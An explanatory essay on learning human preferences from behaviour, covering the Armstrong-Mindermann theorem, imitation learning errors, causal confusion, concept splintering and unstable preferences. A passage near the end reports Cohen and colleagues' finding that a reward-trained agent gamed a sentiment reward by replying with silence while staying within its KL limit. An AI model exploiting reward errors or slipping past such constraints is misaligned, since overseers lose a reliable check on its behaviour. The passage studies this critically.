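Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem. In his *easy goal inference problem*, the solver has unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, and must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. This is easy only compared with the real problem, in which an assistant has two years of messages and an ordinary computer. Christiano considered even the easy problem wide open, and thought it would be very hard to solve even if the person lived in a toy universe and made only simple decisions. He thought cognitive science might one day provide an answer, but was much more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

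A complete policy is enough to mimic a person perfectly, and Christiano argues that ordinary progress in machine learning leads towards perfect mimicry but no further. A model of Mara that puts salt in the tea is more accurate than one that doesn't, so making the model more accurate will not remove the salt. Christiano also doubts that listing all the ways in which people fall short of their goals would be any easier than writing down a complete model of their behaviour. Asking what the human brain is optimising would not help either, because the most likely principled answer is "reproductive success".

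A system can still learn to drive someone from one place to another. In a sufficiently narrow domain, people behave roughly rationally, and a simple error model is roughly right. If a driver brakes late or misses a turning, observers can tell it was a mistake because they know where the driver was going. Christiano contrasts this with designing a city. Suppose a council has refused tall buildings near its station for thirty years. It may have been wrong about how they would affect rents, or it may have valued the view. An assistant that learned from the council's record would build the towers under the first explanation and refuse them under the second, and there is no known goal to show which explanation is right.

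### Wrong goals that predict well

The perverse tea drinker is mathematically possible but very unlikely to exist. Steinhardt and Evans describe more ordinary people whose behaviour would mislead a system in the same way.

Alice, the procrastinator in their simulation, has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last. A person who chose perfectly would do it on the first day or never. If finishing is worth more than the effort, there is a small advantage in submitting early, and if it isn't, waiting does not change that. Alice fits neither pattern, but temptation explains her easily. Suppose the effort costs her 1 and the reward, which arrives a day after the work, is worth 2.4. She divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + d. Then

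working today is worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2

working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3

and every morning she sincerely plans to start tomorrow. On the ninth day tomorrow is too late, and since 0.2 is better than nothing, she writes the paper. She cared about it throughout. The model that allowed only for random noise, which had taken her delay for indifference, put the whole nine days down to noise once she finished. Steinhardt and Evans note that the longer the deadline, the further this model would diverge from one that allows for temptation.

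Another explanation that fits Alice's nine days equally well is that she likes working under pressure and did exactly what she wanted. An assistant that thought she was procrastinating would block out Monday morning for the paper, but if she enjoys the last-minute rush, it should leave her alone.

In their other example, someone spends 99 days on a dull task in order to achieve an important goal on day 100. A system that infers that the person enjoys dull tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A system that infers the goal will be right every time if it also models correctly how the work leads to the goal, but a slight error in that model could bring it below 99%. A developer who chose by accuracy would then pick the system that was wrong about what the person wanted. The error might become apparent only when a shortcut to the goal appeared. The first system would predict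 that the person will carry on with the dull work, and an assistant built on it might not mention the shortcut.

Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that real behaviour is more detailed than this. Someone studying for an exam skips the chapters that won't be on it, and a system that understood the goal could predict that. They find the objection reasonable but point to a discouraging precedent in language modelling. According to linguistic theory, sentences have a tree structure, yet the models that best predicted the next word treated text as a simple sequence. The true structure mattered mainly in rare cases, so getting it right improved overall prediction very little. They suggest giving extra weight to the few predictions that depend most on the person's goals, but someone must first decide which predictions those are.

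Records also tend to leave out day 100. A company that stores a student's online activity has months of visits to course notes, but is less likely to have the final exam result or the internship it led to. Mara's record might contain every evening she spent on a tedious application but nothing about why she wanted the job.

More varied evidence helps with students and dull tasks, but it would not help with some people. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment always worked, perhaps because he denies the risks or is sure he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking correctly predicts his behaviour in many imagined situations. Steinhardt and Evans argue that people still reject this theory because of what they know about addiction, which is hard to write down as a formal assumption.

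### Agreement about mistakes

People constantly infer one another's preferences from behaviour, though the theorem makes this look impossible. Anyone who saw Mara spit out her salted tea would know that she had made a mistake, and observers would agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. Their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so if people reach the same conclusions about one another, they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. This shows that a system with the right assumptions can infer preferences, but not that those assumptions are true or that people share them outside familiar cases. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, people gave different answers, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

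The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a prominent advocate of learning human values from behaviour, has questioned whether the theorem matters in practice. His example is a game that Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, won against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. Kasparov did not play perfectly, but Russell considers it ridiculous to explain his moves as a failed attempt to lose, even though that explanation is possible.

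Armstrong reports the objection in a later post, *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, and agrees about Kasparov. But he adds that he once tried to lose a chess game to encourage his young daughter, and won because she missed the move he had left open. The explanation that is ridiculous for Kasparov is correct for that game. Observers can distinguish the two games because they know that a professional values $700,000 in prize money but not the same sum in Monopoly money. Russell's example therefore shows that context usually makes one explanation far more plausible than its opposite, but only to an observer who already understands the context, which the theorem's observer does not.

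A poker example in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows how opposite preferences can plausibly explain the same action. A woman with a very strong hand has to call or fold against a man who is betting confidently. If she wants his money and judges his hand by the odds, she calls. If she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by losing and judges his hand by his confidence, she also calls, although her reward function for that hand is the exact opposite.

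Watching Alice for longer can reduce this uncertainty, but only with normative assumptions. *Figuring out what Alice wants* acknowledges the objection that the uncertainty doesn't really persist, since one could see what she does when she knows what the man is holding. If she then folds a winning hand, she probably wasn't after his money. This test assumes that she wants the same thing in both hands and doesn't choose perversely, which are very safe assumptions here. Reading her mind directly would require assumptions too. If she were a computer program, one could look for the line of code that estimates the odds from the cards, but its label might be misleading, and brains don't have labels.

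### Assumptions from language models

In a later post, Armstrong proposes that language models could supply the missing assumptions, because they learn descriptions of them from text in which people explain one another's behaviour. He told GPT-3, a model from 2020, that Kasparov had made a suboptimal queen move against Deep Blue while playing for a $700,000 prize, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. The reply was that he definitely did. When Armstrong changed the opponent to a young daughter whom Kasparov was trying to encourage, the reply was that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

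This does not contradict the theorem, as Armstrong says, because the assumptions come from people's writing and not from Kasparov's moves. Some of the assumptions may come from a narrower group, the people whose feedback OpenAI used in training. A reader who commented on the post got the same answers from a version of the model trained with human feedback, but a wide range of unhelpful ones from the original version. Armstrong cautions that the method works on descriptions, so a system might write sensibly about "human flourishing" and still not mean by it what people mean.

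*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng et al., 2025) tested how good the borrowed assumptions are. In one task, models saw which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated with human judges' at 0.97, which strongly supports Armstrong's idea that models have learned to interpret choices as people do.

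In the other task, the models predicted which of two gambles people would take, across 9,831 problems with known answers. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with a rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's choices correlated with it at only 0.48. When Liu and colleagues asked the model to predict monkeys' choices instead, it predicted less rational ones, which were closer to what people had chosen.

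The two results are consistent because people also overestimate how rational others are. A language model that has learned to interpret behaviour as people do will make the same errors, and comparing it with human judges would not reveal them. An assistant that overestimated how carefully Mara chooses would treat some of her mistakes as preferences.

Models can also infer a preference where the evidence shows none. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would take the larger amount, so this choice is almost no evidence of which currency people like. The models still favoured Tenits in their own choices, though the prompt also mentioned that people tend to treat the two currencies differently, which may have led the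 models to look for a preference. Models newer than those in the two studies may make fewer of these errors, but a developer would have to test them against something other than people's opinions.

### Inferring biases and preferences together

Evans and colleagues' program compares many possible people instead of fixing an error model in advance. These people differ in what they want, what they believe, how strongly they discount the future, whether they foresee their own temptations and how randomly they act. The program then finds the combinations of these traits that make the observed actions likely. It could therefore assign a probability of 0.59 to someone preferring the vegetarian café even though they had eaten doughnuts twice and gone to the café only once.

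Fifty people saw the same three trips, and 54% inferred a preference for the café. That figure is a share of people, whereas the program's similar figure is its confidence. With a margin of error of 7 points, the 54% is compatible with an even split. But the experiment does show that people don't simply assume that someone prefers whatever they choose most often.

In a better test of the program, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain a single trip in their own words, without telling them what the walker knew. Some wrote that the walker had given in to temptation, and others that he hadn't known about a nearer doughnut shop or had expected the noodle shop to be open. Few explanations fell outside the categories the program could represent. For both trips tested, the program's three most plausible kinds of explanation matched the participants'. This is good evidence that a program can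 weigh false beliefs, temptation and preference against one another much as people do, at least on a small map with a few restaurants.

The program avoids the theorem by excluding most planners. It can represent a walker who acts at random or gives in to doughnuts, but not one who chooses a restaurant because he likes it least. Its answers also depend on the starting probability it assigns to each kind of walker. The 0.59 rises if very random behaviour is given a lower starting probability. The exclusions and the starting probabilities are both normative assumptions, and they are hard to object to for a walk to lunch.

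Evans and colleagues list finding a standard other than human judgement as a priority for further work. The walker was fictional, so nobody could ask him whether he had wanted the doughnut, and the only measure of success was agreement with the participants.

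## Situations unlike those in the record

Mara's record covers only the situations she has faced. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it has to act in. Suppose her assistant picks the wrong restaurant for 2% of ordinary lunches and 50% of formal dinners. If her record is 99% ordinary lunches and 1% formal dinners, a test on it gives an error rate of 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 50%, or about 2.5%. She then starts a job in which half her bookings are formal dinners. The error rate rises to 26%, although neither her tastes nor the assistant has changed.

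Digital twins seem to do worse on unfamiliar questions, but the studies that found this do not explain why. One possible reason is that a system's own mistakes take it into situations the person never faced. It may also have relied on a cue that works only in the record, or on a concept that no longer fits the world. (The person's preferences may have changed too, but that would cause errors even in familiar situations.)

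### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Suppose an assistant that imitates Mara arranges a work trip for her in twenty steps, including booking flights and a hotel and messaging the people she is meeting. At each step, it has a 1% chance of doing something she would not have done. If its mistakes did not affect later steps, it would make 20 × 0.01 = 0.2 mistakes per trip on average, or one every five trips.

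But suppose the assistant books a flight for the wrong day at step three. Mara has never done this, so her record does not show how she would arrange a hotel around the wrong flight or persuade the airline to change it. The assistant has no examples to copy from here on, and it may get every remaining step wrong.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, state how bad this can get, using a bound that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. Let T be the number of steps and ε the average chance of a mistake in the situations that the person's own behaviour leads to. The chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε, and the first mistake can spoil at most T steps. The expected number of mistakes is therefore at most

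Tε × T = T²ε.

For Mara's trip, the worst case is 0.2 × 20 = 4, compared with 0.2 if errors did not compound. Doubling the number of steps would quadruple the worst case.

Some tasks reach this bound, but only if the mistakes come early. Suppose the assistant has a 20% chance of getting the first step wrong and no chance of getting a later step wrong if it got the first one right. Averaged over the 20 steps, these chances still come to 1%, but the assistant gets every step wrong on one trip in five, an average of four mistakes per trip. If the 1% chance is the same at every step, the worst case is an average of about two mistakes per trip.

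Ross and colleagues saw the problem in a kart-racing game, where a program learned to steer by copying a person on a track that floats in space. Recording more laps did not stop the program from falling off, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a bad position. In a Super Mario game, a program trained to copy a planning program kept getting stuck against obstacles. The planning program always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations did not show what to do right next to an obstacle.

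Their remedy is an algorithm called *DAgger*, short for "dataset aggregation". It trains a copy on the expert's demonstrations, lets the copy act, and asks the expert what they would have done in each situation the copy reached. It adds these answers to the training data, trains a new copy on all the data so far, and repeats. The data soon include positions a good driver would never get into. After five rounds the kart hardly ever fell off the track, and after fifteen it never did.

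With DAgger, the expected number of extra mistakes is at most uTε, plus a constant. ε is the error rate in the situations that the copies reached, and u is the most steps that can be lost to a single mistake if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If Mara could correct any mistake with the loss of one step, u would be 1 and the main term would be 0.2 again. If the wrong flight ruined the trip no matter who took over, u would be 20 and the main term would be 4 again. DAgger therefore helps most with mistakes that the person knows how to recover from.

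To use it, Mara's assistant could plan imaginary trips without booking anything and ask her what she would do wherever the plans went wrong. This would be safe, but she would have to answer a lot of questions about trips she was never going to take.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) found that, with a fixed number of demonstrations, the worst-case loss from ordinary behavioural cloning can grow linearly with the length of the task, T. Doubling the length then only doubles the worst-case loss. The paper bounds the chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in the sequence, and this bound does not depend on the sequence's length. Since a departure can affect at most T steps, the worst-case loss grows with T rather than T².

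This is consistent with the older bound, which takes the error rate per step as given. A longer demonstration contains more examples of the same rule, so a copy can learn to make fewer mistakes per step. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, the copy's shortfall, as a share of the available reward, did not grow with task length. Text-generation tests gave broadly similar but less clear results.

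The linear result requires developers to train the copy with the log-probability formula for behavioural cloning, and the copy has to apply the same parameters at every step. If it learns a separate rule for each step, the growth is quadratic again. The copy must also be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and the expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. Mara does not, and for people like her the growth is quadratic unless their mistakes are recoverable. Cloning may therefore be enough to reschedule her meetings, since she can easily move one back, but it is riskier for a negotiation that one rash email could end.

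Both bounds also assume that the copy acts in the same environment that produced the demonstrations. They cover new situations caused by the copy's mistakes, but not those caused by a change in the airline's rules.

### Learning the wrong cue

A system can also fail in a new situation because it learned to respond to the wrong thing. de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a program that learns to drive from video of the windscreen and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the program learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the recorded driving very well, but on the road the program fails to brake when it should, because the light comes on only after braking. An identical program trained on video without the dashboard learns to brake for pedestrians instead, and drives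 well.

Mara's assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose her calendar turns an invitation grey as soon as she declines it, and her record stores a screenshot taken a moment later. An assistant that learned from these screenshots might decline grey invitations and accept the rest. New invitations are never grey, so it would accept them all, including those from the couple she has been avoiding.

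Testing the assistant on hidden parts of the record would not reveal the problem, because the invitations there are grey too. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes how causally confused programs typically make few errors on recorded data but perform poorly once they act for themselves. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar medical case, in which a program seemed to detect collapsed lungs in medical images but had actually learned to detect chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. The program would have been useless for finding untreated patients.

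More information can make the inference worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained two programs to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and gave one of them additional information about the car's recent path.

| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recorded driving (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
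| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The program with the extra information predicted recorded driving better but covered little more than half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions, although the collision counts varied widely. This is probably because a driver who is braking now was usually braking a moment ago, so a program can easily predict the next action by repeating the last one. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and describes it as widespread. An assistant that renewed every subscription Mara had renewed the year before would score well on her record for the same reason.

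A cloning program learns P(A | X), the probability of an action A when the situation has features X. To cope with new situations, it needs P(A | do(X)), the probability that the person would take the action if someone set those features by hand. The two are very different for the brake light, because drivers in the recordings are nearly always braking when the light is on, but would drive on as before if a mechanic switched it on.

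De Haan and colleagues propose finding the real causes by experiment. If a situation has n features, any of which may influence the person, there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes. They train one network that can act as if any of these sets were correct, find the situations where the resulting policies differ most, and ask the expert about those. For Mara's invitations, it might be enough to ask whether she would accept a non-grey invitation from the couple she always turns down.

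On two simple control tasks, this approach found the true causes with far fewer questions than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one task and tens of thousands on the other to do as well. On Atari games, asking the expert did not work well. The program had to try different policies and compare their scores, which is possible only where a score is available. De Haan and colleagues had mostly added the misleading cues themselves, and they leave more realistic cases to future work.

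### A change of scene

The room an agent is in can also mislead it about what someone prefers. In *Inferring the Unspoken*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents can learn a preference in one place and apply it in another. In a simulation of homes, offices and shops, an agent saw three demonstrations of a preference, such as always washing fruit before cutting it. It then received a vague instruction, such as "prepare an apple", and had to work out which of 290 preferences applied. Some models watched the demonstrations as video, and others read a text log of the objects and actions.

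The table shows how often models identified preferences about the order of tasks, which were the hardest in the main experiments.

| Model | Input | Same room | New room |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Text | 86.90% | 78.01% |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | Text | 86.42% | 76.48% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Video | 68.21% | 52.10% |
| EILEV | Video | 37.53% | 32.69% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | Video | 33.12% | 24.85% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that a preference put into words carries over to a new scene, while models that learn from images partly tie the preference to the background. The two models that read text lost the smallest shares of their accuracy, 10% and 12%, compared with 24% for Gemini. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of words, because the models differed as well as the input, and the text logs came straight from the simulator, so they contained no errors of perception. All the models also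 had to state the preference in words. In percentage points, EILEV lost less than GPT-5.5 (4.8 against 8.9), although it started with much lower accuracy.

A second comparison is more convincing because it keeps the model and the video the same. Xu and colleagues counted how many actions must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn an agent's plan into the correct one. When Gemini planned directly from the videos, its plans needed 16.62 changes on average. They needed 8.43 when it first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and 5.20 when the researchers told it the true preference. Much of the benefit came from considering the preference at all, since asking models to infer it silently also helped. Writing it down did not improve the plans of EILEV, which usually failed to identify the right preference.

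Some of the success in new rooms came from common sense. GPT-5.5 identified 82% of preferences about handling and storing things without seeing any demonstrations, and 92% with them. For preferences about the order of tasks, it identified 19% without demonstrations and 78% with them. Mara's assistant could probably guess that she keeps milk in the fridge, but it would have to watch her to learn that she clears the table before she starts cooking.

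Researchers wrote the simulation's preferences as rules, so each one fit in a sentence. The gap that Spangher and colleagues measured suggests that putting a real person's tastes into words may lose more.

### Concepts that stop fitting

Some preferences, unlike "wash fruit before cutting it", depend on concepts that can break down when the world changes. Franklin and colleagues give death as an example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart was easy to detect and the other features of death followed. Surgeons then learned to stop a patient's heart and restart it. A police AI using the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons for causing multiple deaths.

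Most human concepts refer to collections of features that usually occur together. In a new situation, some of a concept's features may occur without the others, which is called *model splintering*. If the concept is part of what someone wants, it is no longer clear what they want in that situation.

Suppose Mara's assistant holds all calls while she works, except those from her mother. For two years, her mother has always called from the same number, and nobody else has used it. Her mother then gets an AI assistant, which calls Mara from that number to pass on messages. A month later, her mother goes into hospital and calls Mara on the ward's phone.

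| Call | Her mother's number | Her mother on the line | Put through by number | Put through by person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every call in the record | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her mother's AI assistant | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| The hospital ward | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Both rules explain the recorded calls perfectly, so by Bayes' theorem those calls don't change the rules' relative probability. Another two years of ordinary calls wouldn't change it either. If an assistant chose the rule that is easier to check, the one based on the phone number, it would interrupt Mara for a message about a parcel but not for a call from the hospital.

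Franklin and colleagues mention CoinRun, a platform game in which agents learned to reach a coin that was always on the right. When researchers moved the coin, the agents tended to ignore it and run to the right.

The hospital call is easy for anyone who knows why people take calls from their mothers. The call from the AI assistant is harder, because Mara may not know whether she wants such calls put through until she has had a few. Armstrong's *“Generalised” models* mentions a more serious case, a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s. This person could be loyal to Croatia, communism and Yugoslavia while rarely having to choose between them. After Yugoslavia broke up, they had to choose, and even a complete record of their life in the 1980s might not have shown which loyalty they would put first.

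Franklin and colleagues call the remedy *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to a new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. They recommend continual retraining and testing on data unlike the training data. These steps mainly help detect that a concept has splintered, and someone still has to decide which parts of its meaning to keep.

### Familiar parts in new combinations

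A situation can be new even if every part of it is familiar. In an early test, Jiang, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues trained a language model called Delphi on 1.7 million moral judgements about everyday situations (*Can Machines Learn Morality?*, 2021). People who checked Delphi's answers accepted 92.1% of them. The answers took some account of context. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save your child as okay, and killing a bear to please your child as wrong.

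After Delphi went online, users found that adding a pleasant phrase could reverse its judgement in a case that should have been easy. It approved of committing genocide if that made everybody happy. In everyday life, acts that make everybody happy are usually harmless, so the phrase may have been a misleading cue. The frequent instability of people's moral judgements hardly explains a mistake about genocide. Delphi's high score on everyday cases didn't reveal the problem, because few of those cases combine a mass killing with a happy result.

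Newer language models have probably been trained on text about Delphi's mistakes. If they now correctly answer the questions Delphi got wrong, that is weak evidence about how they would judge a combination of circumstances nobody has written about. To find out, a developer would have to keep inventing new combinations.

### What an imitator cannot rule out

A good imitator is least informative in a new situation. After forty rescheduled meetings, it can give almost no probability to Mara cancelling the whole series. In a situation she has never faced, it has to give some probability to many different actions, including some she would never take, because it has no evidence against them. This is sensible as a forecast, but it becomes a problem if developers use the imitator as a safety limit, as *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) explains.

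Developers often train a language model to earn reward while penalising it for moving too far from an imitator of human text. The penalty stops the model from exploiting errors in the reward. It usually measures distance by the *KL divergence*,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) log(P(a) / Q(a)),

which is large when policy P often takes actions that are very unlikely under policy Q.

Suppose Mara would never send money to a stranger, but her imitator gives this a probability of 1% because the evidence doesn't rule it out. The divergence of Mara from the imitator is log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, so the imitator is very accurate. An assistant that sends money to strangers 1% of the time has zero divergence from the imitator, so it passes the test. But its divergence from Mara is infinite, because it sometimes does something she would never do.

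Cohen and colleagues prove a stronger result for an ideal imitator that considers every computable explanation of a person and gives shorter ones more weight. Any explanation that fits Mara's record can be extended with an instruction to do whatever earns the most reward once an event absent from the record occurs, such as her first night in a foreign hospital. The extended explanation fits the record equally well because the event has not happened yet. If the instruction takes 20 extra bits to write, the extended explanation is at least 1/2²⁰ as probable as the original, or about a millionth as probable.

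An assistant that only copied the imitator's choices would hardly ever act on such an explanation, but one trained to maximise reward can seek it out. It incurs the penalty for switching to the new behaviour once, and can then continue with almost no further penalty. This is dangerous because the reward is only an estimate of what people want, and behaviour that scores extremely well may do so because of errors in that estimate.

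Collecting more data helps very little. The limit in the proof depends on the record's length only because events missing from a longer record take slightly more words to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The ideal imitator is impossible to build, so researchers looked for the same effect in a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's replies and was also the imitator that the agent could not stray too far from. The agent learned that if the teacher said nothing, the student often said nothing either. A blank reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward, and blank replies were so short that many more of them fit into the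 conversation.

Under the tighter of two limits, the agent could still behave in a way to which the imitator gave a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. The imitator had therefore overestimated how likely a human was to behave this way. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the original Mixtral teacher over the trained agent 85% of the time under the tighter limit and 89% under the looser one.

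The experiment supports only part of the theory. Silence was a simple behaviour that the imitator had failed to rule out. But the agent did not wait for an unprecedented event, and its silence was rude rather than catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues also discarded one of the four agents with the tighter limit because it had not learned to earn enough reward.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the imitator with a *pessimistic* one, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible explanation of the person gives it. Suppose one explanation of Mara gives Thursday a 90% chance for the moved meeting and Wednesday 10%, while another gives 80% and 20%. The pessimistic imitator uses 80% for Thursday and 10% for Wednesday, and asks her in the remaining 10% of cases. If the true explanation is among those it considers, the imitator gives zero probability to anything she would never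 do. It also asks less often as it learns. But nobody knows how to compute it for a realistic system, and they are reluctant to recommend a rough approximation, such as a group of models, where a mistake could be catastrophic.

Mara has never thought about the city plan, and the plausible explanations of her past statements and actions would disagree much more about it. Her complaints about traffic may have been about the noise or about being late, and until now fewer cars would have helped with both. The plan would make her street quieter but might lengthen her commute. Suppose an explanation based on noise gives her a 90% chance of supporting the plan, and one based on travel time gives her 10%. An ordinary imitator that finds them equally plausible would put her support at 50% and could answer the council either way. A pessimistic imitator would answer that she supports the plan 10% of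 the time and that she opposes it 10% of the time, and would ask her the other 80% of the time.

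## Questions the person has not settled or cannot judge

Asking Mara about the city plan is useful only if she has a view and can judge what the plan would do. She may never have decided how much she values a quieter street compared with her friend's shop. If so, the assistant has no settled preference to predict. Or she may know that she wants a lower rent but not know whether taller buildings would bring it. Any answer she gave then might change once she understood the plan.

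A housing economist could help Mara with the rent, but no expert could tell her how much her friend's shop should matter. She may not know what she thinks about that until someone makes her choose.

### Two bets at a casino

In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference while they are answering a question, instead of reporting one they already had. He describes many experiments in which equivalent ways of asking about a preference produced different answers. Economists usually assume that the answers will match. If Mara would rather have a tram than a new park, for example, she should also be willing to pay more for the tram.

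In one of these experiments, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein offered people at a Las Vegas casino two bets, with chips worth 25 cents each.

| Bet | If it wins | If it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 11/12 chance of gaining 12 chips | 1/12 chance of losing 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2/12 chance of gaining 79 chips | 10/12 chance of losing 5 chips |

The safe bet gives an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gives a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and participants chose them about equally often. When participants then named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, they asked more for the long shot about 88% of the time. Even among those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot.

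This inconsistency can cost money. Suppose someone prefers the safe bet but values it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. A trader can sell them the long shot for 12, swap it for the safe bet, which they like better, and then buy the safe bet back for 8. The person has lost 4 chips without playing either bet. Some participants kept to this pattern even though it left them open to such trades.

Slovic's explanation for preference reversals is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, while people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds. When he and his colleagues replaced cash with prizes that are harder to convert into a price, such as a week's cinema pass, reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

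The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the result. They listed thirteen possible flaws, including the fact that psychologists had run the experiments, and designed a study that avoided them. The reversals persisted. Later economists eliminated them in markets with repeated trading, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. The experiments don't show whether the participants had preferences all along and needed practice in expressing them, or formed them in the market.

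Public decisions produce the same effect. In one study, people chose between two road-safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other people saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Their figures implied that only 4% would have chosen the more expensive one. In another study, 41% of participants chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

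Mara's view of the tram could therefore depend on whether the council asks if she supports it or how much she would pay for it. An assistant might predict both answers correctly and still have no reason to call either one her preference. Slovic limits his claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as careers, surgery and changes to the environment, so it has little bearing on whether she likes the Thai place.

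### Defending a choice they did not make

People can also fail to notice when someone else changes their answer, which psychologists call *choice blindness*. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed participants pairs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. The experimenter hid a second card, showing the other face, behind the one on display, and could then hand participants the face they had rejected as if they had chosen it (*Choice Blindness summary*, 2011). Participants often failed to notice the swap and explained why they had picked the face they were handed.

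*Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested people on their moral opinions rather than on choices between two photographs, in which few people have much at stake. Its paper survey secretly reversed two of each participant's answers, and 69% of participants missed at least one reversal. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had written moments before.

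*Self-delivered misinformation*, a 2017 study, reports less dramatic results. The experimenters moved three of each person's answers by an average of 56 millimetres along a 96-millimetre scale. Participants missed 39% of the changes, and 72% of participants missed at least one. But they corrected the other 61%, which someone with no opinion would have had no reason to do. Those who missed a change may have forgotten their answer or trusted the paper in front of them. The experiments show that people can sincerely give reasons for a view they did not hold a minute earlier, but they do not show that those people had no view.

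### The same patients, ten times

Asking people the same hard question repeatedly gives the clearest evidence of unsettled preferences. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of two studies, six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the details to make participants less likely to recognise the repeats.

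One of the hard pairs looked like this.

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly working hours afterwards | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | Underweight | Obese |

Participants chose patient A 53% of the time. On average, each person picked the patient they usually favoured only 86% of the time. Someone with exactly that rate would give different answers on two randomly chosen occasions about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). In the three easy pairs, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. Only 5 of the 52 participants were perfectly consistent on all six pairs.

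Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. People spent longer on answers that departed from their usual choice, an average of 13.7 seconds for this pair compared with 9.1. They also had to confirm each decision, and they went back less than 2% of the time. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail, and found that answers varied most when the two patients scored nearly the same under those weights.

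A person who chooses patient A on Monday and patient B on Tuesday may be indifferent between them, in which case the two choices are consistent. But as Boerstler and colleagues point out, the patients care which of them is chosen. A hospital that tossed a coin between them would need a better justification than the decision-maker's lack of a preference.

They also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions across every pair of patients. Predictions from two sessions of the same person matched on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 73.4% for models of two different people. This small difference understates how consistent people were, because the models of different people were trained on all of each person's sessions, while the single-session models had much less data. Even for a simulated person who followed fixed rules without error, predictions from different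 sessions matched on only 88.6% of pairs.

### Noise or a change of mind

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study that used patients with eight features and up to five sessions. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. The researchers then trained models to predict each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least consistent group than for the most consistent. For a single model trained on everyone, the difference was 5 points. Some gap was inevitable because the least consistent group changed their answers so often.

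Keswani and colleagues argue that the inconsistency is not just random noise, because it increases as decisions get harder. This argument is weak because the noisy-choice formula predicts the same pattern from random error alone.

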